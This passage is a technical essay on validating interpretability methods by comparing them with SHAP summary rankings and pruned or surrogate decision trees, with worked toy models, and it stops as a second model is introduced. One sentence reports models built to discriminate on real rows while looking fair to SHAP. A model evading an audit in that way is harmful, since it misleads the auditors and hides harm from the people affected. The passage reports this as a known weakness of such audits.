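# Checking an interpretability method against SHAP and decision trees: what agreement shows and what it does not

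## How new explanation methods are checked against SHAP and decision trees

Much of applied machine learning works on tables. Each row describes one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant. One column holds the outcome, and the others hold features, such as age or blood pressure. A model is trained on these rows and then predicts the outcome for new rows. Many accurate models, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, combine the features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the models' parameters. An explanation method takes such a trained model and describes what its outputs depend on or how it computes them.

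Explanation methods often produce a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's influence. A local attribution covers one prediction, such as the high risk a model assigns to a particular patient. A global attribution covers a whole dataset, and researchers often build it by averaging local ones.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the best-known attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to assign each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. That value is the feature's share of the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed to the model. *midr* (2025) defines a feature's SHAP importance as the mean absolute value of these local values over a dataset. Sorting the features by this global score produces the SHAP summary ranking.

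A decision tree is a model simple enough to read. It reaches a prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single features ("is the patient older than 60?"), and pruning removes the branches that contribute little. People commonly treat the features tested near the top of the tree as the most important.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it is accurate about the model, and plausible to the extent that it seems right to people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, point out that the two need not go together. They give the example of a heatmap that marks the image regions behind a model's verdict "this is a bird". If the heatmap highlights something odd, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or has accurately exposed a flawed model. To find out, the viewer would need to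 know how the model actually reasons, and for most trained models nobody does. Researchers therefore compare the new method with an established one whose answers they already trust.

### The steps of the check

In its full form the check runs as follows.

1. Train a model on a table and confirm that it predicts well on rows kept out of training.
2. Run the new explanation method on the model and list the features with the highest scores.
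3. Compute SHAP values over the dataset and sort the features into a SHAP summary ranking.
4. Fit a decision tree, prune it to a readable size and note the features in its top splits.
5. Compare the lists, either by counting the features they share or by computing a rank correlation.
6. Report a match as validation of the new method.

Here SHAP and the tree serve as comparison methods, or baselines. Methods sections usually give too little prominence to two choices in this procedure. In step 3, researchers may compute SHAP values for the model under study or for another model of the same data, typically a tree ensemble for which the computation is fast. In step 4, they may train the tree on the true outcomes, which makes it a label-trained tree and a second model of the data, or on the outputs of the model under study, which makes it a surrogate tree. If a baseline describes a model other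 than the one under study, the check compares two models and two explanation methods at once.

### The check in published work

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. One group, "Mutual Coherence", covers comparison with other explanation methods and has 19 references, while tests on datasets with a known right answer have 119. These counts include only papers that proposed a version of a test, so they are a poor guide to how often researchers run each test.

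In the online catalogue that accompanies the review, DFKI, the German research centre where the team works, distinguishes two versions of the practice. In the first, researchers pick a reference method that they assume to be trustworthy. SHAP is a common choice because of its theoretical grounding, and the entry lists five studies that score attributions by their similarity to SHAP estimates: Ancona and colleagues (2019), Zhang and colleagues (2019), Malik and colleagues (2021), Jin and colleagues (2023), and Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024). In the second, researchers run several methods without treating any of them as the reference, and take high agreement as a sign that the methods are converging on a reliable explanation. The entry gives seven references for this version, including Jain and Wallace (2019) and Krishna and colleagues (2022). The entry also cites Kumar and colleagues (2020),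 who caution that validating one explanation method with another can pass on shared biases or assumptions and gives only limited evidence of correctness.

*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) compared SHAP, as the new method, with gain, an existing measure of feature importance, and found close agreement. The hospital study trained an ensemble of boosted trees on 1,534 stroke patients, using 1,714 features available on the day of admission, to predict which patients would be worse off at discharge (262 were). It ranked the features by the variance of their SHAP values, instead of the usual mean absolute value, and by gain, the total reduction in the model's error from all splits on a feature. A standard score of stroke severity came first in both rankings, and 18 of the top 20 features matched. Both rankings describe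 the same ensemble, so differences between models could not affect the comparison, but the study did not fit a separate pruned tree.

In other papers, the matches are looser than the wording suggests. *TabNet* (2019) introduced a neural network for tables that selects a few features at each step and so produces its own importance scores. On the Adult Census Income data, a standard benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, the paper describes TabNet's feature ranking as "consistent with the well-known methods", including SHAP. Age comes first in both rankings, but marital status is second for SHAP and ninth for TabNet, and the two top fives share only three features. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.64 over the twelve features. The paper also credits the comparison rankings to earlier publications, so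 the SHAP ranking describes a model from earlier work, not TabNet. A later variant, *InterpreTabNet* (2024), similarly lists its feature scores beside rescaled SHAP values from XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used kinds of boosted tree ensemble.

In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters to classify table rows written out as text, and built a SHAP-like method to explain it. For comparison, they ran SHAP on an XGBoost model and called the result a "proxy ground truth". On the same census data, the two global rankings correlated at about 0.65, almost exactly the figure for TabNet. They took this to mean that the language model picks up the same basic signals as the tree ensemble but relies on different internal logic. They also removed features one at a time, and the language model's confidence fell faster when they followed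 their own method's ranking than when they followed XGBoost's. This is a reason to doubt the label "ground truth", since it would be odd for another ranking to do better if the XGBoost ranking were the truth about the language model.

In some cases part of the agreement follows from the definitions. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) show how to split a model's output into parts due to single features, pairs and larger groups. Their main result is a theorem, but they also provide a practical estimator and report "strong overall agreement" with SHAP-based explanations in plots and rank correlations. They explain that when the features are independent, dividing each part equally among its features gives exactly the SHAP values. A match in that case is a useful sign that the estimator works, but it gives little independent support for the explanations.

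Researchers tend to use single decision trees more informally in these checks. In his master's thesis, *Benchmarking of Post-Hoc Local Interpretability Methods for Classifying Malicious Traffic*, Kushnir (2020) compared SHAP with LIME on traffic from hijacked household devices. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction. Where he could, he also compared both methods with the path that an input takes through a decision tree, but he treated the path as another perspective and left it out of his formal metrics.

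Some researchers draw narrower conclusions from agreement. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that predict students' answers, compares two variants of SHAP that handle omitted features differently. It concludes from their agreement only that the order of the features does not depend on the choice of variant. It does not claim this about the size of individual attributions, and gives an example where the sizes visibly differ.

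### Data, behaviour and internals

How much a match with SHAP or a decision tree shows depends on what the new method claims to describe. It may describe patterns in the data, such as which features go with the outcome among patients or customers. It may instead describe the model's input-output behaviour, which is how its predictions change as its inputs change, or the model's internal computation, which is the steps it takes from input to prediction.

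Papers easily move from findings about a model to claims about the world. Nohara and colleagues found that the ratio of two blood proteins, albumin and globulin, ranked high in their SHAP analysis, which the clinicians had not expected. This finding describes the ensemble's behaviour. The abstract presents the ratio as an important prognostic factor for stroke, a claim about patients that further assumes the ensemble has learned a real pattern.

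The comparison methods can be mixed in the same way. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), a study of language models working in groups, checks its SHAP-based conclusions against random forest importance, logistic regression coefficients, chi-square association and mutual information. One feature, whether the base model ended up with the correct answer, ranks first on most of these measures and third on mutual information. Chi-square and mutual information are statistics of the data that can be computed without training a model. Their agreement is good evidence that the feature is associated with the outcome, but it doesn't show that a given model uses the feature, since the model may get the same information from another column.

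On an easy dataset, almost any sensible method will agree with any other. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on simulated data in which only two features carried information. SHAP ranked those two highest for all three models, as expected when the other features are noise by construction. A method that computed correlations in the data without using the model could have produced the same top two.

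*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares attributions across models of different classes, such as trees and linear models, on 24 real datasets. When all models were trained and tested on the same rows, attributions correlated perfectly within a class but at only 0.369 between classes. Accurate models of the same data can therefore depend on different features, so a new method that correctly describes a neural network may not match a tree.

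In *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, Harris and Grzes hoped that similar explanations from the two kinds of model would help to encourage trust. On simulated data in which no feature was related to the outcome, their forest explanations still favoured some features over others, which they count as an error. The ranking is wrong about the data, but it may be quite accurate about the forest, because a tree has to split on something and a forest trained on noise does use the features it splits on.

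A method that uses only a program's outputs cannot distinguish two programs that compute the same result in different ways. For example, one program may double a number by multiplying it by two and another by adding it to itself, and their outputs are identical for every input. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a loose parallel in large pretrained models for tables. Some of these models take a weighted vote over the labels of the example rows, while others with similar accuracy compare the new row with an average for each class. The team confirmed each mechanism by intervening on it. Similar accuracy is a weaker condition than identical behaviour, but the study shows that accuracy alone did not reveal how the models worked. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which studies one such model's internal representations, argues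 that feature importance computed after training, as in existing work, does not reveal the mechanisms behind a decision.

A decision tree trained on the labels is a reasonable comparison for a method that claims to find patterns in the data, and the workings of any particular model hardly matter to that claim. If a method claims to describe a model's behaviour, the relevant comparisons are SHAP values for that same model and a surrogate tree that closely reproduces its outputs, since a tree trained on the labels is evidence about the data. SHAP and decision trees provide very little evidence about a method that claims to recover internal computation, because its output must be reduced to a list of features before it can be compared, and that list leaves out the new part of the claim.

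It helps to have a model small enough to work through by hand. Model A takes three features, x1, x2 and x3. Each equals +1 or −1 with probability one half, independently of the others, and the model returns

Model A = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3.

For the input x1 = +1, x2 = −1, x3 = +1, the output is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

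## What a SHAP summary ranking measures

Model A outputs 2 for the input (+1, −1, +1), and its average output over all eight possible inputs is 0. SHAP divides this difference of 2 among the three features.

### From one prediction to a ranking

The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of sharing a group's winnings among its players. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, apply the rule to a model by giving feature i the share

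φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here M is the number of features, and S is a group of features that leaves out i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that expected output when the value of feature i becomes known too. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. These fractions add up to 1 across all groups S.

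A trained model needs a value in every column, so computing v requires a rule for filling in the features outside S. The most common rule keeps the features in S at their actual values, copies the others from rows of background data, and averages the model's outputs.

In Model A each feature averages 0, so a person who knows none of them expects an output of 0. Learning that x1 = +1 raises the expected output by 3, whatever the person already knows about x2 and x3. The change is 3 for all four possible groups S, and their weights (1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3) sum to 1, so the SHAP value of x1 is 3. Similarly, the SHAP values of x2 and x3 are −2 and 1. The three values add up to 2, the difference between the model's output and the expected output of 0. On other inputs the signs can change but the sizes stay the same, so the mean absolute values are 3, 2 and 1, and the SHAP summary ranking is x1,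 x2, x3.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that, for any linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its value minus its average. The global score therefore depends on the data as well as the model. If x1 were +1 in 99 of every 100 rows, its score would drop from 3 to about 0.12 and it would rank last, even though Model A would be the same.

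The sign of a SHAP value is also easy to misread. In the worked example, x2 has a SHAP value of −2 because it is below its average in that row, yet raising x2 raises the output. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, such as that a feature has a negative impact on the outcome. They then simulated data from known linear relationships. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects in sign or in order, even with accurate models and independent features. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average improved the match (for x2 it gives −2 / −1 = 2, the correct coefficient), but they still advise against using SHAP for definite claims about data.

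The main argument for Shapley's rule is that no other rule has the same set of properties. Lundberg and colleagues list three: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. They illustrate the last property, consistency, with a small tree that outputs a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 20, and for a patient with both symptoms SHAP splits the remaining 60 equally, giving each symptom 30. When they add 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, the SHAP value for cough rises to 35 and the value for fever stays at 30. Gain, the error reduction from a feature's splits, ranks cough below fever in this second tree. Consistency is an advantage over gain, but it holds only once v is fixed, and the name "SHAP" does not specify v.

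### Choices hidden in the word "SHAP"

Background data is the simplest of these choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists a row of zeros, the average row and a sample of training rows among the common references. If the reference for Model A is instead the single row in which every feature is −1, the reference output is −6 and the same input has SHAP values of 6, 0 and 2. The value for x2 is 0 because x2 already equals its reference value. Both sets of SHAP values are correct, but the first explains the difference between the output of 2 and the average output, while the second explains the difference between 2 and −6.

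SHAP variants also differ in whether the filled-in values depend on the known ones. Interventional SHAP ignores the known features when it draws the missing ones, so it may combine a child's age with an adult's income. Conditional SHAP draws the missing features from rows that match the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree in general only when the features are independent, as they are in Model A.

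Duplicate features show how far they can diverge. Suppose a model returns x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 in the data.

| Features in S | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | x1 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 | x1 |
| **SHAP value of x1** | x1 | x1 / 2 |
| **SHAP value of x2** | 0 | x1 / 2 |

The two rules give different SHAP values because of the third row. Under the interventional rule, knowing x2 doesn't help predict the model's output, because x1 is drawn independently of x2. Under the conditional rule, x1 can be inferred from x2, so x2 gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. The mean absolute SHAP values of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 under the interventional rule, and 1/2 and 1/2 under the conditional rule.

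Researchers disagree about which answer is better. Kumar and colleagues cite Merrick and Taly (2019), who regard credit for an ignored feature as a paradox, and Adler and colleagues (2018), who want to detect this kind of indirect influence. An auditor looking for a stand-in for race in a lending model might well agree with Adler and colleagues, while someone who wants to know what the model computes would prefer the interventional version.

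Both rules have drawbacks. With d features, exact conditional SHAP requires knowing 2^d distributions, which in practice means building more models of the data. Interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible rows. For example, if one column is the product of two others, filling in the three separately will almost always break that relationship, and the model was never trained on such rows. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real rows but not on the artificial rows that SHAP generates.

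Under the conditional rule, the shares also depend on which columns count as features. For example, if a model returns the product of two independent features a and b, each +1 or −1, each feature receives half the output. If a copy of b is added to the table, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give two thirds to a and one sixth each to b and its copy. Feature a now ranks first instead of tying with b, although the model's outputs on real rows have not changed.

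The choice of algorithm matters too, because an algorithm may estimate a different value function from the one in its definition. Kernel SHAP works with any model and fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs for many partly filled-in rows. Its original definition is conditional, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it fills in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, which makes it interventional in practice. TreeSHAP is an exact and much faster algorithm for trees and ensembles of trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a default version that follows the branches and weights them by the number of training rows in each, and an option that treats the features as independent. The default version counts as conditional, but a tree that splits only on x1 holds no information about x2, a copy of x1, so TreeSHAP gives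 x2 no credit, while exact conditional SHAP would give it half. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP are approximations for neural networks. Deep SHAP passes differences from the background rows backwards through the layers, and Gradient SHAP averages the network's gradients at points between the background rows and the input.

SHAP values can also be numerically inaccurate. Li, Yu and Low (2026) report in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that the error of Linear TreeShap, a fast variant, can be up to 10^15 times that of their own algorithm. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found that the SHAP software and exact Shapley values almost never ranked features in the same order for Boolean classifiers. However, their exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, so SHAP run on a sample of real rows would estimate a different quantity even without numerical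 error.

### TreeSHAP and Eject

*Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) changes only the value function in Shapley's formula. A small tree of the kind the paper discusses shows why. The tree first tests x1, then tests x2 if x1 is low or x3 if x1 is high. The output is −1 if the second feature tested is low and +1 if it is high. Assume that equal numbers of training rows end in each of the four leaves.

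A row with low x1, low x2 and high x3 gets the output −1, and the tree never tests x3 for this row. TreeSHAP still assigns x1, x2 and x3 the values −1/2, −3/4 and +1/4. The credit for x3 comes from the orders in which x3 becomes known before x1. While x1 is unknown, the row might still take the other branch, where a high x3 would lead to +1.

Campbell and his co-authors wanted such features to receive zero. In their version, Eject, v follows the row's path down the tree until it meets a feature outside S, then returns the value of the last node it passed, so branches off the path have no effect.

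One comparison of TreeSHAP and Eject used the activity of 12,770 genes in breast cancer patients. A random forest of 10,000 trees, trained on 295 patients, predicted two-year disease-free survival with 68% accuracy on 380 others. For these patients, TreeSHAP assigned nonzero values to features that no tree had tested on the patient's path, and some of these values were as large as the average over all features. In a boosted ensemble trained on the same task, TreeSHAP identified feature 3973 as the main driver for one patient, while Eject gave it a very small value. Eject gave large values to two other features, for which TreeSHAP gave moderate values of the opposite sign. Interventional SHAP and TreeSHAP gave nearly identical results by comparison.

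TreeSHAP is not wrong here, because x3 would have decided the output if x1 had been high, which is a fact about the model's input-output behaviour. Eject is closer to a record of the tests that the trees performed on one patient. Its values can differ between two trees that compute the same function but test the features in a different order. In a second experiment, on survey data about mortality, general trends such as the one between pulse pressure and risk were clearer in the TreeSHAP values. A physician explaining one patient's result and a researcher studying the model as a whole could reasonably choose different methods.

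### What the average discards

The summary ranking reduces thousands of local values per feature to one number. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a feature that always raises the prediction can score the same as one that always lowers it. The ranking also hides interactions. In the product model a × b, both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 1/2, the same as in the model (a + b) / 2, where each feature has a separate effect. Lundberg and colleagues offer SHAP interaction values, which can distinguish the two cases, but the standard ranking does not use them. They split each feature's share into a main effect and a part for its interaction with each other feature, and for the product the main effects are zero.

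Averages also hide differences between subgroups. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) ranked features by four statistics of the same SHAP values. In a model of the Adult census data, capital loss came eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, the distance between its largest and smallest SHAP value. A few people with extreme losses accounted for the range. Capital gain came third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the three most important features for only 20% of people, and working hours for 34%. For most people in the data, capital gain has less influence than a reader would conclude from the usual ranking by mean absolute value.

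The software also offers a dot plot, often called a beeswarm plot, which shows much of the information that the bar chart of averages omits. For each feature, it shows one dot per row, positioned by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's own value. For Model A, the dots for x1 would sit at −3 and +3, with all the high values of x1 on the right, so the direction of the effect is visible. For the product model, the colours would be mixed on both sides, which suggests an interaction but doesn't show which other feature is involved. Papers that use "SHAP summary" for both plots make it hard to tell how much information went into a comparison, since a match with the bar ranking covers only the order of the features.

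People who have the fuller plot may not use it. Okeson's team interviewed ten developers who worked with such tools, and all of them used the averaged ranking somewhere in their work. In a second study, seven of them first saw the usual bar chart with dot plots and scatter plots, and most described the model in terms of a few top features. After they also saw the three alternative rankings, they became less certain about what the model had learned, and some found outliers and possible errors in the data. The sample was very small and everyone saw the material in the same order, so the study cannot show how common this overconfidence is. The participants also worried that comparing several rankings would take too long.

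### The formal criticisms

Kumar and colleagues question the additivity axiom, which requires a feature's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its shares in each. The axiom suits additive models such as Model A. For a product of d independent features centred on zero, however, every feature receives exactly f(x)/d, even if one has a far larger value than the rest. The equal split is defensible because doubling any factor doubles the product, but it does not show which small change to the input would alter the prediction most.

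They make a similar point with a single feature. Let x follow a standard normal distribution and let the model return 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value is 2. A person hoping for a higher score might take the positive value as a reason to increase x, but any change from 1 lowers the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) turned this into a general theorem about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and linear if, in a model made of separate one-feature terms, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. The theorem concerns a user who tries to infer from the attribution for one input how the model behaves when a feature changes nearby,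 for example whether the output rises or falls. It shows that no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

With only one feature, completeness means the attribution equals f(x) minus the average of f. If we change f near x so that it falls where it used to rise, keep f(x) the same, and adjust f further away to restore the average, the attribution doesn't change. It therefore can't show whether f rises or falls around x.

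The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around x, with some background data outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the redrawn functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not. For Model A, the SHAP values do reveal the direction of each effect to anyone who knows that the model is linear. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so SHAP could still work well on the models that training tends to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility and report failures on average as well, in theory for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They suggest answering the question directly by running the model repeatedly with the feature changed.

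Huang and Marques-Silva define importance logically, calling a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier takes three features, each 0 or 1, and returns x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, the output is 0. The values of x1 and x2 alone guarantee this output, so x3 is irrelevant. Yet the exact Shapley value of x3 is 1/8, compared with −1/4 for x1 and −3/8 for x2. They also found classifiers in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, or a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), extends the misranking result to Boolean functions with any number of variables.

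These proofs concern exact values for yes-or-no features, and the 2023 examples treat all inputs as equally likely, so estimation error and correlated data cannot account for the results. However, the proofs depend on how relevance is defined. A user of SHAP can reply that x3 is irrelevant only to someone who already knows x1, and that Shapley's formula is designed to include cases where x1 is unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) in effect accepts this description but objects to the practice, arguing that an explanation should leave some groups of features out of the average. The result shows conclusively that a SHAP ranking should not be read as a list of the features that guarantee a prediction, but it is a weaker argument against using SHAP to measure average influence.

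These results all concern individual predictions, whereas Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, study the global score. They show that, for interventional SHAP, a feature with a score near zero is not always safe to drop. They constructed a function on data that lie on a ring, in which the first feature has a SHAP value of exactly 0 at every data point although the output clearly depends on it. This happens because of the function's values away from the ring, where there are no data but SHAP still runs the model. They found the function with an optimisation program, so the example proves that such cases exist but gives little indication of how often they arise in trained models.

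Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately, then compute and average the SHAP values on the shuffled table. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature there. For small nonzero scores, they assume the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if a feature's score is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model below d²ε, where d is the number of features. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. The bound is loose. With ten features, it is uninformative unless ε is below 0.01, because the squared difference cannot exceed 1. It also applies to the average over shuffled rows, many of which may never occur in reality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues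 say there are better ways to select features, and they present the fix for people who use SHAP for this anyway.

Li and colleagues study how to rank features for single predictions of decision trees. They want the top features to produce a high output on their own and the remaining features to produce a low one. They prove that Shapley values, and a wider family that contains them, are generally unreliable for finding such a ranking, and they attribute this to the linearity axiom. Their own ranking method drops that axiom and scores better in experiments that add or remove features in order. The proof applies only to this objective, which is sensible but differs from the quantity in Shapley's formula.

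### What SHAP can be a reference for

These results show that the quantity SHAP's formula defines differs from several things people take it to show, such as the effect of a small change, the set of features that guarantee an outcome, or whether a column can be deleted. They don't show that SHAP values depart from the formula. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that papers state the assumptions behind their attributions. For a summary ranking, a usable statement would name the model, the rows explained, the background data, the filling-in rule, the algorithm and the statistic used to combine the local values.

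With those settled, SHAP is a sound reference for one aspect of the model's input-output behaviour. It measures how much, on average, learning a feature's value changes the expected output. A new algorithm designed to compute this quantity faster should reproduce SHAP's numbers, and a discrepancy means that one of the two programs has an error. A method designed to measure something else, such as which tests a decision tree applied to a particular patient, may disagree with SHAP and still be right.

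## What the splits of a pruned decision tree measure

SHAP averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. A decision tree tests features in one order, which the algorithm that grows the tree sets by choosing, at each step, the split that immediately reduces error the most.

### Growing and pruning

The standard algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It starts with all the training rows in a single group, the root node. It tries every possible test on every feature, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and uses it to divide the rows between two child nodes. It then repeats the search in each child. The algorithm is greedy: it picks the best test at each step, regardless of which tests might follow.

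For numerical outcomes, the best test is the one with the largest reduction in variance:

gain = Var(parent) − [ (n_L / n) × Var(left) + (n_R / n) × Var(right) ].

Here n is the number of rows in the parent node, and n_L and n_R are the numbers of rows that go left and right. When the outcomes are classes, such as "ill" and "healthy", CART replaces the variance with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the node's rows in class k. The impurity is 0 if all rows belong to one class and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two classes. A feature's total importance in the tree is the sum of the gains from its splits, each weighted by the share of rows that reach that split.

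Suppose we fit a tree to the outputs of Model A, 3x1 + 2x2 + x3, on all eight inputs. The outputs have a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Splitting on x1 leaves two groups with a variance of 5 each, so the gain is 9. The gains for x2 and x3 are 4 and 1. The tree therefore tests x1 at the root, x2 on the second level and x3 on the third, which matches the SHAP summary ranking. The gains are the squares of the SHAP scores (3, 2 and 1), so the relative differences between features are larger. For example, x1 has 64% of the total gain but 50% of the total SHAP score.

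A fully grown tree usually fits some of the noise in its training rows, and pruning removes the splits that contribute least. CART's cost-complexity criterion selects the subtree T that minimises

R(T) + α|T|,

where R(T) is the tree's error on the training rows, |T| is its number of leaves (end nodes), and α is a penalty for each leaf. Researchers usually pick the α that gives the best predictions on rows they have held back.

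The full tree for Model A has eight leaves and no error. A quarter of the rows reach each x3 split, so each of these splits reduces the overall error by 1/4 and adds one leaf. Pruning with any α above 1/4 removes all the x3 splits, and any α above 2 removes the x2 splits as well. But Model A uses all three features in every prediction. If a feature is missing from a pruned tree, its splits didn't reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty, but the model may still depend on it.

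### Label-trained trees and surrogate trees

A tree trained on the labels is a second model of the data, so its splits give no direct information about a neural network trained on the same table. The two models may also differ in accuracy. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik trained both kinds of model on a heart disease dataset. The networks classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly, compared with 71.0% for trees grown by C4.5, a standard algorithm similar to CART.

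TREPAN, introduced in the mid-1990s, is an early and influential method for building surrogate trees. It replaces the true labels of the training rows with the network's predictions, then grows a tree to reproduce those predictions. An ordinary tree has fewer rows to learn from as it gets deeper, but TREPAN can generate new rows that satisfy all the tests leading to a node and use the network to label them. In the original experiments, it considered at least 1,000 rows before choosing each split. It draws the feature values for the new rows independently, so, like interventional SHAP, it may run the network on combinations that never occur in reality.

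TREPAN's splits can also combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three are true". This makes the trees compact, but their top splits don't give a simple list of features to compare with another ranking.

Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same classification:

fidelity = (number of test rows where tree output = model output) / (number of test rows).

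For numerical outputs, fidelity is usually measured as the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. TREPAN's fidelity, measured as how often its trees matched the networks' predictions, was 94.1% on the heart data, 95.9% on congressional votes, and 92.4% and 85.7% on two DNA tasks. On the second DNA task, the trees matched the true labels slightly more often (87.6%) than they matched the networks.

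### What high fidelity leaves open

Two accurate models agree on most cases because both are usually right. On the DNA task with 92.4% fidelity, the networks were right on 94.1% of test cases and the label-trained C4.5 trees on 90.3%. The two must therefore have agreed on at least 84.4% of cases, although the trees had learned nothing from the networks. A fidelity score should be compared with the score of a label-trained tree for this reason. Rare outcomes can also inflate fidelity. If a model flags 2% of patients as high-risk, a tree with no splits that calls everyone low-risk has a fidelity of 98%. Dembinsky and colleagues mention calculating fidelity separately for each class, which would show that this tree matches the model on none of the high-risk patients.

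Even a surrogate trained on the model's outputs can reproduce most of them using different features. Suppose a table records nine symptoms, each present in half of the patients and independent of the others, and a model predicts illness if at least five are present. The table also records the patient's ward, which matches the model's prediction in a random 90% of rows. Any single symptom matches the prediction in only 64% of rows, so a greedy surrogate splits on the ward first. Adding a split on one symptom below it would not change any of the tree's predictions, so pruning can easily leave only the ward split. The pruned tree has 90% fidelity, but the model does not use the ward, so interventional SHAP would give the ward a score of zero.

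Fidelity can also vary within a tree. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about predictions with decision trees, reports fidelity for each leaf as the estimated probability that the model's prediction matches the leaf's. This is more useful than the overall figure for explaining a single case, but in the ward example both leaves would score 90%.

Fidelity can depend heavily on the dataset. *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost* (Pensa, Crombach and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of approximating a boosted ensemble with small trees on 20 public datasets. Fidelity on test rows ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. Two of the methods build a collection of trees for different groups of rows. The third builds a single tree, and its fidelity was below 0.90 on nine datasets and as low as 0.71 on one. On several datasets, the single tree used an average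 of about ten tests per prediction, which is a lot to read. The paper's own method uses SHAP values to choose the features for each tree, so a match between those trees and SHAP would be partly due to how the trees were built.

Studies of other kinds of surrogate found similar limits. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found linear surrogates that closely reproduced a neural network's outputs but missed what made the network predict better than simpler models. Some of these surrogates predicted the outcome worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that matching predictions did not imply matching attributions.

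According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to eliminate the gap in outputs by converting any boosted ensemble or random forest into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. They also proved that checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. An exact tree would completely describe the ensemble's input-output behaviour, but the order of its splits would still come from the tree-building procedure.

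### Model C, where SHAP and the tree disagree

Model A is a sum of separate effects, which makes it an easy case. The second worked model contains an interaction:

Model C = 2x1x2 + 0.5x3.

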